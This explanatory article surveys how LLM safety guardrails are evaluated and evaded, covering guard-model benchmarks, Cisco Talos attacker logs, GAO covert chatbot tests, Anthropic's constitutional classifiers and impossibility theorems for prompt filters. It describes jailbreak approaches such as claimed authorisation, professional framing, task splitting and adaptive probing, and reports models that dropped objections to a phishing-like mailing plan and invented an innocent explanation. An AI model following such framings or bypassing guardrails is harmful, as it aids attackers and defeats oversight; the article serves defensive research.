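Companies that build guard models can download the jailbreaks that people posted publicly in 2022 and 2023. A guard model that does well on those jailbreaks may therefore have learned to recognise harmful requests in general, or only those particular ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guard models on published prompts and on prompts he had written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

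### Ten guard models on published and new prompts

The test set has 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, with 1,300 from public sources and 145 new ones. The public prompts are plain harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, jailbreaks from two collections, and harmless prompts, mostly from ordinary conversations. Just over half of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or business, for example as part of a thesis or a security audit. The rest include emotional appeals, fictional framings, direct attempts to override instructions, and borderline questions.

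Each model judged each prompt once. A program read the verdict from the model's reply and counted it as correct if the model had blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points. Young does not tabulate a split for the tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard with an overall accuracy of 38.0%.

| Guard model | Overall | Published prompts | New prompts | Gap | Estimated gap, harmful prompts only |
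|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 46 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4 | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 26 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 30 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5 | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 2 |
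| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4 | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 3 |

Part of the gap that Young reports comes from the mix of prompts. Going by the totals in his paper, 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. Most of these models rarely block harmless prompts, so those prompts raise the published score substantially but barely affect the new one.

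The last column removes this effect. Let $a_{\text{pub}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ be a model's accuracy on the two groups, and suppose that its accuracy on harmless prompts, $b$, is the same in both. Its accuracy on harmful prompts alone is then

$$h_{\text{pub}} = \frac{1300\,a_{\text{pub}} - 500\,b}{800}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = \frac{145\,a_{\text{new}} - 10\,b}{135}$$

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, where $b$ is 97.3%, the formulas give an accuracy of 22% on published harmful prompts and 19% on new ones, so its 26-point gap shrinks to about three points. Qwen3Guard's gap grows, because its accuracy on harmful prompts falls from 91% to 30%. Only ten of the new prompts are harmless, so a wrong assumption about them would change any of these estimates by less than nine points.

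Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how small the gap is, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. But that model was right about roughly half of the harmful prompts in both groups, and random guessing would also produce no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B has a gap of 38 points, yet it was 29 points better than the smaller model on the published prompts and came within three points of it on the new ones.

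The models also differ in strictness. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught 58% of all harmful prompts and LlamaGuard-3-8B only 22%, which Young takes as a sign that smaller models may generalise better. But the smaller model also correctly passed only 64% of harmless prompts, while the larger passed 97%, so it may just have a lower effective threshold for flagging prompts. Young recorded only verdicts and not scores, so we can't tell from his data whether the smaller model is any better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

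Guard models sometimes answer a prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%, and sometimes they wrote the text they should have blocked. Young suspects that certain prompts bring back the behaviour of the general chat models that developers turned into these guard models. Users would normally never see such a reply, because the service only checks it for a verdict. The damage depends on whether the service allows or blocks a request when it finds no verdict.

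### Did the guard models train on the test prompts?

Young suggests that contamination may explain the gap. A test is contaminated when a model's training data contain the test prompts or close copies of them, so the model can give the right verdict from memory. It is reasonable to suspect this of Qwen3Guard, because its developers used a very large training set and released the model about two years after many of these jailbreaks appeared online. Young concedes that his results cannot prove contamination.

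Contamination is hard to defend as a general explanation, because the models also did badly on published jailbreaks, which anyone could have trained on. Across the models, 57% of the verdicts on one jailbreak collection and 55% on the other were wrong. Young also found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten models misjudged. Since only 145 prompts are new, at least 146 of those 291 came from public sources. Many are familiar role-play jailbreaks.

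Contamination is more plausible for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, the three models that did well on the published prompts. But even these models may not have seen the test prompts. A model trained on other jailbreaks from the same websites would learn their usual style, and would then do well on the published prompts and badly on a request that mentions a thesis.

The new prompts differ a lot in style from JailbreakBench requests, which state openly what the user wants. The models' error rates ranged from 9 to 28% across JailbreakBench's categories, but the error rate was 77% on requests framed as research and 97% on requests framed as business. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught a quarter of the business prompts, and the other models caught almost none. The new prompts also deal more with corporate espionage, customer service and fraud.

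Some of the new prompts may also be harmless under a guard model's own policy. Young's borderline category includes a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. He reports a false negative rate of 88% for the category, so he must have labelled nearly all of its prompts as harmful. One of the emotional appeals asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. A general-purpose guard model has little reason to block either prompt. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could all have applied stricter rules than the guard model does, in which case its "errors" on these prompts would be a policy shift.

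A researcher would have to change one thing at a time to separate the explanations. The decisive control is a set of new prompts that match the published ones in style and subject but have never been public. The table below shows the accuracy expected under each explanation.

| Test prompts | If the model memorised the test | If unfamiliar wording is the problem | If unfamiliar subjects are the problem |
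|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | High | High | High |
| New prompts, same style and subjects | Low | High | High |
| Published requests, professional wording | Low | Low | High |
| New subjects, same style as published prompts | Low | High | Low |

Annotators would also need to label every prompt under each model's written policy and set aside those it allows. Researchers can check for memorisation with less work by testing a guard model released before the prompts were public. Developers can check more directly by searching their own training data.

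The design of Young's test is a bigger concern than its sample size. He reports a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop. But several of his categories contain only ten prompts, so a single prompt changes a model's result in such a category by ten points. He also wrote the prompts himself and acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to work.

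### The same harmful request in two wordings

A paired test avoids most of these problems. The researcher takes harmful requests in plain language and rewords each one without changing what the user is asking for, so the subject, policy and correct label stay the same. The public test set WildGuardTest is a step towards this because it separates plain prompts from adversarial ones, which lets researchers report results for each group. A strict comparison also requires linking each adversarial prompt to the plain request it came from, because otherwise one group may still contain harder subjects than the other.

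As an invented example, suppose that a researcher tests a guard model on 200 such pairs:

| | Reworded version blocked | Reworded version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version blocked | 115 | 65 |
| Plain version allowed | 5 | 15 |

The guard model catches 180 of the plain requests (90%) and 120 of the reworded ones (60%). The 130 pairs in which both versions get the same verdict contribute nothing to the difference. All the information about the effect of wording is in the other 70, where rewording turned a block into a pass 65 times and did the opposite 5 times. If $n$ is the number of pairs, $c$ the first of these counts and $d$ the second, the drop in detection is

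$$\frac{c-d}{n} = \frac{65-5}{200} = 30 \text{ percentage points}$$

McNemar's test, which Young uses to compare models on the same prompts, also applies here. Its statistic, $(c-d)^2/(c+d)$, is 51. If wording made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

The guard model allowed 15 requests in both wordings. It may not recognise their subjects as harmful, or its policy may permit them. Young's comparison can't be used to separate these cases from requests that became hard to recognise only because of their wording.

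A simple scoring rule shows how a classifier can fail when the intent stays the same. Let $h$ be 1 if the text as a whole shows a harmful aim, $e$ be 1 if it contains explicit words such as the name of a crime, and $p$ be 1 if it mentions a professional setting. Suppose that training has produced the score

$$s = h + 3e - p$$

with a threshold of 2. A plain harmful request has $h = 1$ and $e = 1$, so it scores 4 and the guardrail blocks it. After rewording, the explicit words are gone and the request mentions an audit. The aim is still harmful, so $h$ remains 1, but the score drops to 0.

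If nearly all harmful examples in the training data use explicit words, this rule makes few mistakes on that data, so training does little to make the model rely more on $h$. Relying on explicit words is a shortcut, a problem that also affects classifiers tested on unfamiliar datasets. The professional setting lowers the score further because most training examples that mention one are harmless. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because an ordinary harmless request also scores 0.

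Real guard models are far more complicated than this, but they learn from the same kind of correlation. Training on reworded harmful requests can shift the weight towards $h$ if the training data also contain harmless requests in the same style. Otherwise, the model may learn to block every mention of an audit. A paired test also needs harmless pairs, to show whether a guard blocks legitimate requests. Schwarz found his probes' many false alarms because his pairs included such requests.

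### What attackers type

Researchers who write test prompts have to guess how attackers will word theirs. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, analyses prompt logs and other files that real attackers accidentally left exposed on computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the attackers mostly used closed models, which are available only through a company's service.

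Most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding or other technical tricks. Many users said they owned the equipment. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays people to report flaws in its systems. Some attackers split a project into tasks that each looked harmless, or stored a general claim of authorisation in files that the model read at the start of every session. One group wrote its instructions in neutral terms, and the analysts found little or no sign that any model objected.

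One case resembles a paired test, because the plan stayed the same while the description changed. An operator wanted to send bulk email to lists with tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that people on one list had never signed up for his service and called the plan close to phishing. He replied that these people were former users of his own site. The model withdrew its objection without asking for evidence and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

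Models did sometimes refuse. One repeatedly objected to helping an operator whose attack tool was already connecting to hijacked devices, but only after it had built the basic tool. In another case, a model refused and the attacker switched to one without safety training, which did the work. Models also often asked inexperienced bug hunters for proof of authorisation, but in some of these conversations the model continued when the user merely repeated that the work was for a bug bounty.

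A claim of permission is weak evidence because it costs nothing to make. Bayes' theorem shows how much it should change a guardrail's estimate:

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{legitimate})} \times \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{legitimate})}$$

Suppose one in five requests to test a website's security comes from an attacker. If half of the attackers and half of the legitimate users say they have permission, the probability that a request with this claim comes from an attacker is still 20%. If attackers learn that the claim works and 90% of them make it, while still half of legitimate users do, the probability rises to 31%. A classifier trained on older data, in which mostly honest users mentioned permission, would lower the request's risk score because of the claim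 when it should raise it.

More training on text cannot fully solve this, because a legitimate tester and an attacker can send the same sentence. To tell them apart, the service would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified account. Cisco Talos describes one apparently legitimate researcher whose instructions listed which systems he was allowed to test. Such a list is more informative than a bare claim of permission, but an attacker could write one too.

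The logs are a poor basis for estimating how common each approach is. Cisco Talos reports neither how many prompts its analysts read nor how often each approach succeeded. The logs come from people careless enough to expose their files, and more careful attackers may use other methods. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would also leave less behind than someone who built a working tool. The analysts could not always tell whether a user was an attacker or a legitimate tester. The logs also cover only computer crime and fraud, so they are weak evidence of how people ask for help with other things, such as weapons.

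Even so, judging by the logs, Young's business and research prompts look closer to real misuse than the role-play jailbreaks that fill many test sets. A guardrail could catch every old role-play template and encoded message and still miss the most common approach in these logs. The resemblance is limited because Young tested single prompts, while the attackers worked through long sessions in which the model could see files, earlier requests and the results of its own actions. Some of the clearest evidence of the attackers' aims appeared in that surrounding material.

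### Government investigators against four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released in November 2026, covers two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. Investigators tried each scenario on two platforms. Their requests triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals, removed content and account suspensions. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and within 12 hours they obtained information from each platform that GAO considered usable for planning an attack.

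*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators first tried prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each follow-up on the platform's last answer, and this worked. This resembles Young's result, in which published attacks failed and new ones succeeded. But besides using new wording, the investigators could learn from every refusal, an advantage that the next section examines.

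It is unclear whether plain claims of permission also worked in GAO's tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists role-play, encoded text, disguised purposes and gradual escalation as techniques the investigators used. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO withheld both the prompts and the methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which technique worked on which platform, so the tests neither confirm nor contradict what Cisco Talos found.

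Both the logs and the covert tests record how a whole system behaved. A chatbot's refusal may come from the model's own training or from a separate guardrail, and the user usually cannot tell which. A harmful answer is easier to interpret. If a guardrail was screening the requests, it must have let that one through. For any set of harmful requests,

$$P(\text{user gets harmful help}) \le P(\text{guardrail lets the request through})$$

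If 30% of harmful requests succeeded against a system, its guardrail's false negative rate on them would be at least 30%. It could be much higher, because the model refuses many requests that the guardrail misses. This minimum applies only if a guardrail was running and its policy forbade the requests. Neither source establishes this or gives a success rate. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for comparing the platforms.

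Investigators made the plans by combining the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not always make clear which details came from ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions mistakes in the answers, including inaccurate maps and an attack date on which no event was taking place. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not made one. That comparison matters less for judging a guardrail, though, because a policy can forbid an answer even when the same information is available elsewhere.

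Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy. By this count of individual responses, more than 99% were acceptable, but GAO judged that the conversation as a whole had produced usable information. Either the three bad responses were enough, or the investigators assembled the plan from responses that each looked acceptable on their own. A guardrail that scores each response without the rest of the conversation would have trouble detecting the second case.

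OpenAI also replayed the requests behind those responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that the newer model generally refused more of them or gave safer alternatives, although nobody outside the company has verified this. The investigators had improvised these requests in response to the older model's answers. With the newer model, they would have seen different refusals and written different follow-ups.

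## Anthropic's classifiers against attackers who adapt

An attacker who can see which requests a guardrail blocks can search for its gaps. The classifier in the 2023 stream missed only 5.5% of jailbreaks after nine months, but nobody was targeting it. In an early experiment on spam, an attacker who knew how the filter worked raised its miss rate from 20% to 100% in one move. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has paid people to attack its own classifiers and published the results.

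### Classification as a game

Spam filters met this problem two decades before guardrails did. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described it as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier's owner moves first and fixes a rule $C$. The adversary then changes harmful messages, and only those, to get them past the rule. Changing message $x$ into $x'$ costs the adversary $W(x,x')$, and getting the message through is worth $\Delta U$. If $x'$ is the cheapest version that $C$ lets through, the adversary's best move is

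$$A(x) = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } C \text{ blocks } x \text{ and } W(x,x') < \Delta U \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Methods for ordinary drift don't allow for this kind of feedback.

The experiment used 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam emails and blocked 2 legitimate ones. Dalvi and colleagues then let a simulated spammer make up to 20 small changes to each spam email, and the filter missed all 481. Its accuracy was still 83%, because five in six emails were legitimate and it passed nearly all of those.

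They also built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best move. For each incoming email, it adds up the probability of all the spam the spammer would have disguised as that email. This brought the misses back down to 93, with no false alarms. However, the calculation assumes the developer knows the spammer's costs and plan. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Each retraining made the current disguise count as evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped it, and the next retraining made it count as innocent again. Keeping old attacks in the training set, as Piet and colleagues did, should prevent this cycle.

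The spammer in this game knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who first have to learn about the classifier. They found efficient ways for attackers to learn enough to evade simple linear classifiers. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since they can't see the guardrail's scores but can usually see whether they got an answer.

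For a guardrail with score $s$ and threshold $\tau$, let $V(x)$ be all the versions of a harmful request $x$ that would still get the attacker what they want. A test set estimates how often a typical harmful request scores at or below $\tau$. An adaptive attacker needs only

$$\min_{x' \in V(x)} s(x') \le \tau$$

A guardrail that blocks 99.9% of the versions still fails by this standard. Its protection is the time an attacker needs to find a version it doesn't block.

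### How quickly attempts add up

If each attempt independently has the same chance $p$ of getting through, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

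Real attempts aren't independent, because a small variation on a failed request will usually fail for the same reason. Suppose there are ten approaches, nine of which never work against this guardrail and one of which works 1% of the time. The average chance per attempt is 0.1%, but an attacker who picks one approach at random and uses it for 1,000 attempts has only a 10% chance of success. Spreading the attempts evenly over all ten approaches raises the chance to 63%. If the attacker can tell from the first few replies which approach comes closest, they can use it for nearly all the remaining attempts and will almost certainly succeed.

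The operator can also react, for instance by suspending an account after repeated blocked requests. The formula therefore doesn't reliably predict how any particular attacker will fare, but it shows why a low miss rate on single prompts offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

### Training classifiers from a written list of rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's first system of this kind. It targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers start from a "constitution", a policy that lists what the classifiers should allow as well as what they should block, and turn it into training data:

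1. The developers write the two lists. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model with no training to refuse writes requests for every category, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Another model filters out any accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.
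4. The developers add ordinary harmless text and fine-tune language models on the whole collection.

The labels come from the rules, so nobody has to label thousands of prompts by hand. If the policy changes, the developers can edit the lists and generate new data. But a language model writes the harmful examples, and real attackers may word their requests differently.

One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the reply as the model writes it, estimating after each token whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. During training, the estimate at token $t$ is

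$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{j \le t} \sigma(z_j)$$

where $z_t$ is the raw score and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first every token affects the result separately, which keeps training stable. By the end, the estimate can only stay level or rise, which matches how the system works in use, where it can't undo a decision to stop the reply.

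Sharma and colleagues measured each safeguard's effect on a random sample of the prompts from their tests with human attackers. With only the main model's safety training, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16%, because many participants had altered their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

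### Thousands of hours against the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. This kind of paid testing is called red-teaming. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had ten target questions, and an automated grader compared the detail in each answer with that in an unguarded model's answer.

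None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. Nine reports had more than six answers at that level, and none had more than five in full detail. Most of the best reports exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on an error in the code around the classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

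If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate per hour of work, finding none in 4,720 hours would put that rate below about one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. That limit applies to the participants as a group, and a few specialists could be much faster.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for normal use. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers on a constitution for chemical weapons. These raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 more refusals) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked from 14% to 95% on a collection that included kinds of attack absent from their training. But the test was automated and the collection was fixed.

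A public test soon showed that universal jailbreaks were possible. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats between 3 and 10 February 2025. Four teams earned $55,000 in total, and one passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that result and gives the added cost and refusals as reasons for building a successor.

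### Reading the request and reply together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking the old design again. Its main weakness was that the output classifier checked the reply without the request, and a harmful reply can look harmless to a reader who doesn't know what the user asked. The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks each new part of the reply in the context of the request.

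Attacks that get past classifiers often make the main model less useful. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. This loss is part of the attacker's $W$ in the game above. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a smaller classifier screened the traffic first and passed on about 10% of it. Unlike the first stage in the cascade of Kramár and colleagues, this one never blocks anything, so its false alarms use some extra computing but don't affect the user.

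In the final version, the first stage is a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the external classifier together did better than either alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, so an attack that fools one is less likely to fool the other.

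Training the probe required a solution to a problem with streaming. The label describes a whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges start with the same harmless text as innocent ones. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate on those shared openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and gave each position the weight

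$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j}}$$

A position with an average score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −4. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a large penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

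### What the four systems achieved

Cunningham and colleagues tested their rebuild of the first generation alongside the three newer designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table gives computing use relative to the rebuilt first generation.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Computing cost | Live traffic refused |
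|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version's clearest improvement is that it uses less computing. If the rebuilt first generation added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as the original did, the final version adds less than 1%.

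The evidence on refusals is weaker than the headline drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. Those figures come from different measurements, one on only 5,000 conversations. The rebuilt first generation refused just 0.073% of live traffic, and the final version refused slightly more than the two designs before it. An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Both generations produced more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which a later section covers.

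The final version has the lowest vulnerability rate, at one per 198,000 queries against one per 53,000 for the first generation. But its rate rests on a single vulnerability, and if the two systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15% chance of a difference at least this large in the new system's favour. Pooling the three newer designs gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which lowers the corresponding chance to between 4 and 5%. The newer designs are probably harder to break than the first generation, but there is too little data to rank them against one another.

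Even this calculation treats queries as independent. In the final test, people sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many must have been small variations on the same idea. Anthropic had also changed the rules for the last two tests and replaced four of the eight target questions. Participants no longer used up credits with each query, which may have encouraged them to send more and so lowered the rate per query. But they also received sample questions with grading criteria, which improved their submissions.

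Paid volunteers are not the most capable attackers either. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The table's zero for that system means only that nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak.

### Expert hours as a measure

A guardrail that someone will eventually break can still be worth having if breaking it takes a long time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore measures how long the institute's own experts need. They tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the earlier system. Breaking the later system's safeguards required a new universal jailbreak and more than seven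 hours, about 40 times as much effort.

The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The effort needed to find them has increased only for some systems and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, reports that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

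Hours of effort are easier to interpret than a miss rate, but they depend on who does the work and what counts as success. The institute's seven hours can't be compared directly with Anthropic's bounty results, because the testers, questions and standards differ. The published times also cover only people who succeeded. The one vulnerability found in Anthropic's final version took its finder 30 hours, but the participants spent 1,736 hours in total. Someone planning an attack would want both figures, because most participants failed.

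For the exchange classifier, the only attack that got answers to all eight questions took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the later cascade took an average of 33 hours each, although the success rate per query was almost the same. With so few successes, a single fast or slow attacker can change the average considerably.

Sharing a jailbreak greatly reduces the average time spent per attacker. If one person spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and 300 people use it before the company blocks it, the search took six minutes per user. In the institute's 10-minute result, someone else had already done the search. How quickly a company finds and blocks a new jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how long the jailbreak took to find.

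### Why a weak filter cannot catch everything

Adaptive testing has defeated many published defences. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no fast prompt filter would be good enough, even if developers improved it after each failure.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles from cryptography. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that must be done step by step. If a prompt contains a harmful instruction locked inside a puzzle, a powerful model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that finishes much sooner than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, or even tell that the prompt contains an instruction.

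More formally, let $G$ be a source of varied harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues show that there is a model, along with a source $G'$ of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that every sufficiently fast filter $F$ satisfies

$$\big|P(F \text{ blocks } x \mid x \sim G') - P(F \text{ blocks } x \mid x \sim G)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for a tiny $\varepsilon$. The first probability is the filter's detection rate on these attacks and the second is its false positive rate on the harmless prompts. A filter that blocks 1% of the harmless prompts can therefore catch hardly more than 1% of the attacks. Changing the threshold doesn't help, since it moves both rates together.

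The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals while in use. Ball and colleagues defend the speed condition by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would need its own safeguards, and that its owner could use it in place of the model. This argument is not entirely convincing, because a classifier that only returns a verdict can do less harm than a model that writes full answers. A classifier as large as the model could still be a sensible guard, though running it would take a lot of compute.

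The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns a model built for the proof. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but they note that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands input that a weaker monitoring model does not.

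Checking replies avoids some of the difficulty, because a filter can recognize a harmful answer in plain language even if the request was disguised. A separate theorem shows that a model could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem uses a definition of harm that the filter can't check directly. This is a more serious concern for something like a complex business plan with hidden consequences than for plain dangerous instructions.

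The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe because the probe reads the main model's activations. Once the model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may contain some trace of the request's meaning, which the probe could use with little extra computation. A simple linear probe isn't guaranteed to detect that trace, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals.

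The theorem also doesn't rule out making attacks harder. It shows that undetectable prompts exist for a specially constructed model, but it doesn't establish how long someone would need to find one that works on Claude. In the spam game, the adversary attacks only when $W < \Delta U$, so a guardrail that raises $W$ stops everyone whose expected gain is below the new $W$. Raising the time needed from 10 minutes to seven hours would put off a curious user but probably not a determined group planning a serious attack. The UK AI Security Institute sees a further benefit, which is that delay gives governments and companies time to prepare other protections. It calls the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it easily an "adaptation buffer".

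## Classifiers tested on a dataset they were not trained on

A guardrail can fail even when nobody is trying to get around it, because the requests come from a dataset it was not trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect with 18 public datasets. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when their training data included other prompts from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training.

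### Two ways of splitting the same data

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 105,034 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text an AI agent will read, such as an email or the output of a tool.

For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. He then trained a logistic regression on them, which multiplies each activation by a weight and turns the sum into a probability.

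Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together and divides them into parts, here five, called $F_1$ to $F_5$. The developer trains on four parts, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) uses the datasets themselves, $D_1$ to $D_K$, as the parts. If $\mathcal{D}$ is all the data and $f_A$ is a classifier trained on $A$, the two kinds of test are

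$$\text{CV}_j = \text{Metric}(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus F_j},\, F_j), \qquad \text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i)$$

HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, has 400 prompts in this collection. A classifier tested on one of them has trained on about 320 of the others in cross-validation, but on none of them in LODO. Fomin merged one small dataset into a larger one with the same system prompt, so $K$ is 17.

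Researchers who study how classifiers transfer between domains have long left one domain out of training at a time and tested on it. Fomin did this with datasets of malicious prompts and measured how much it changed the results.

### An invented example: recognising the source instead of the harm

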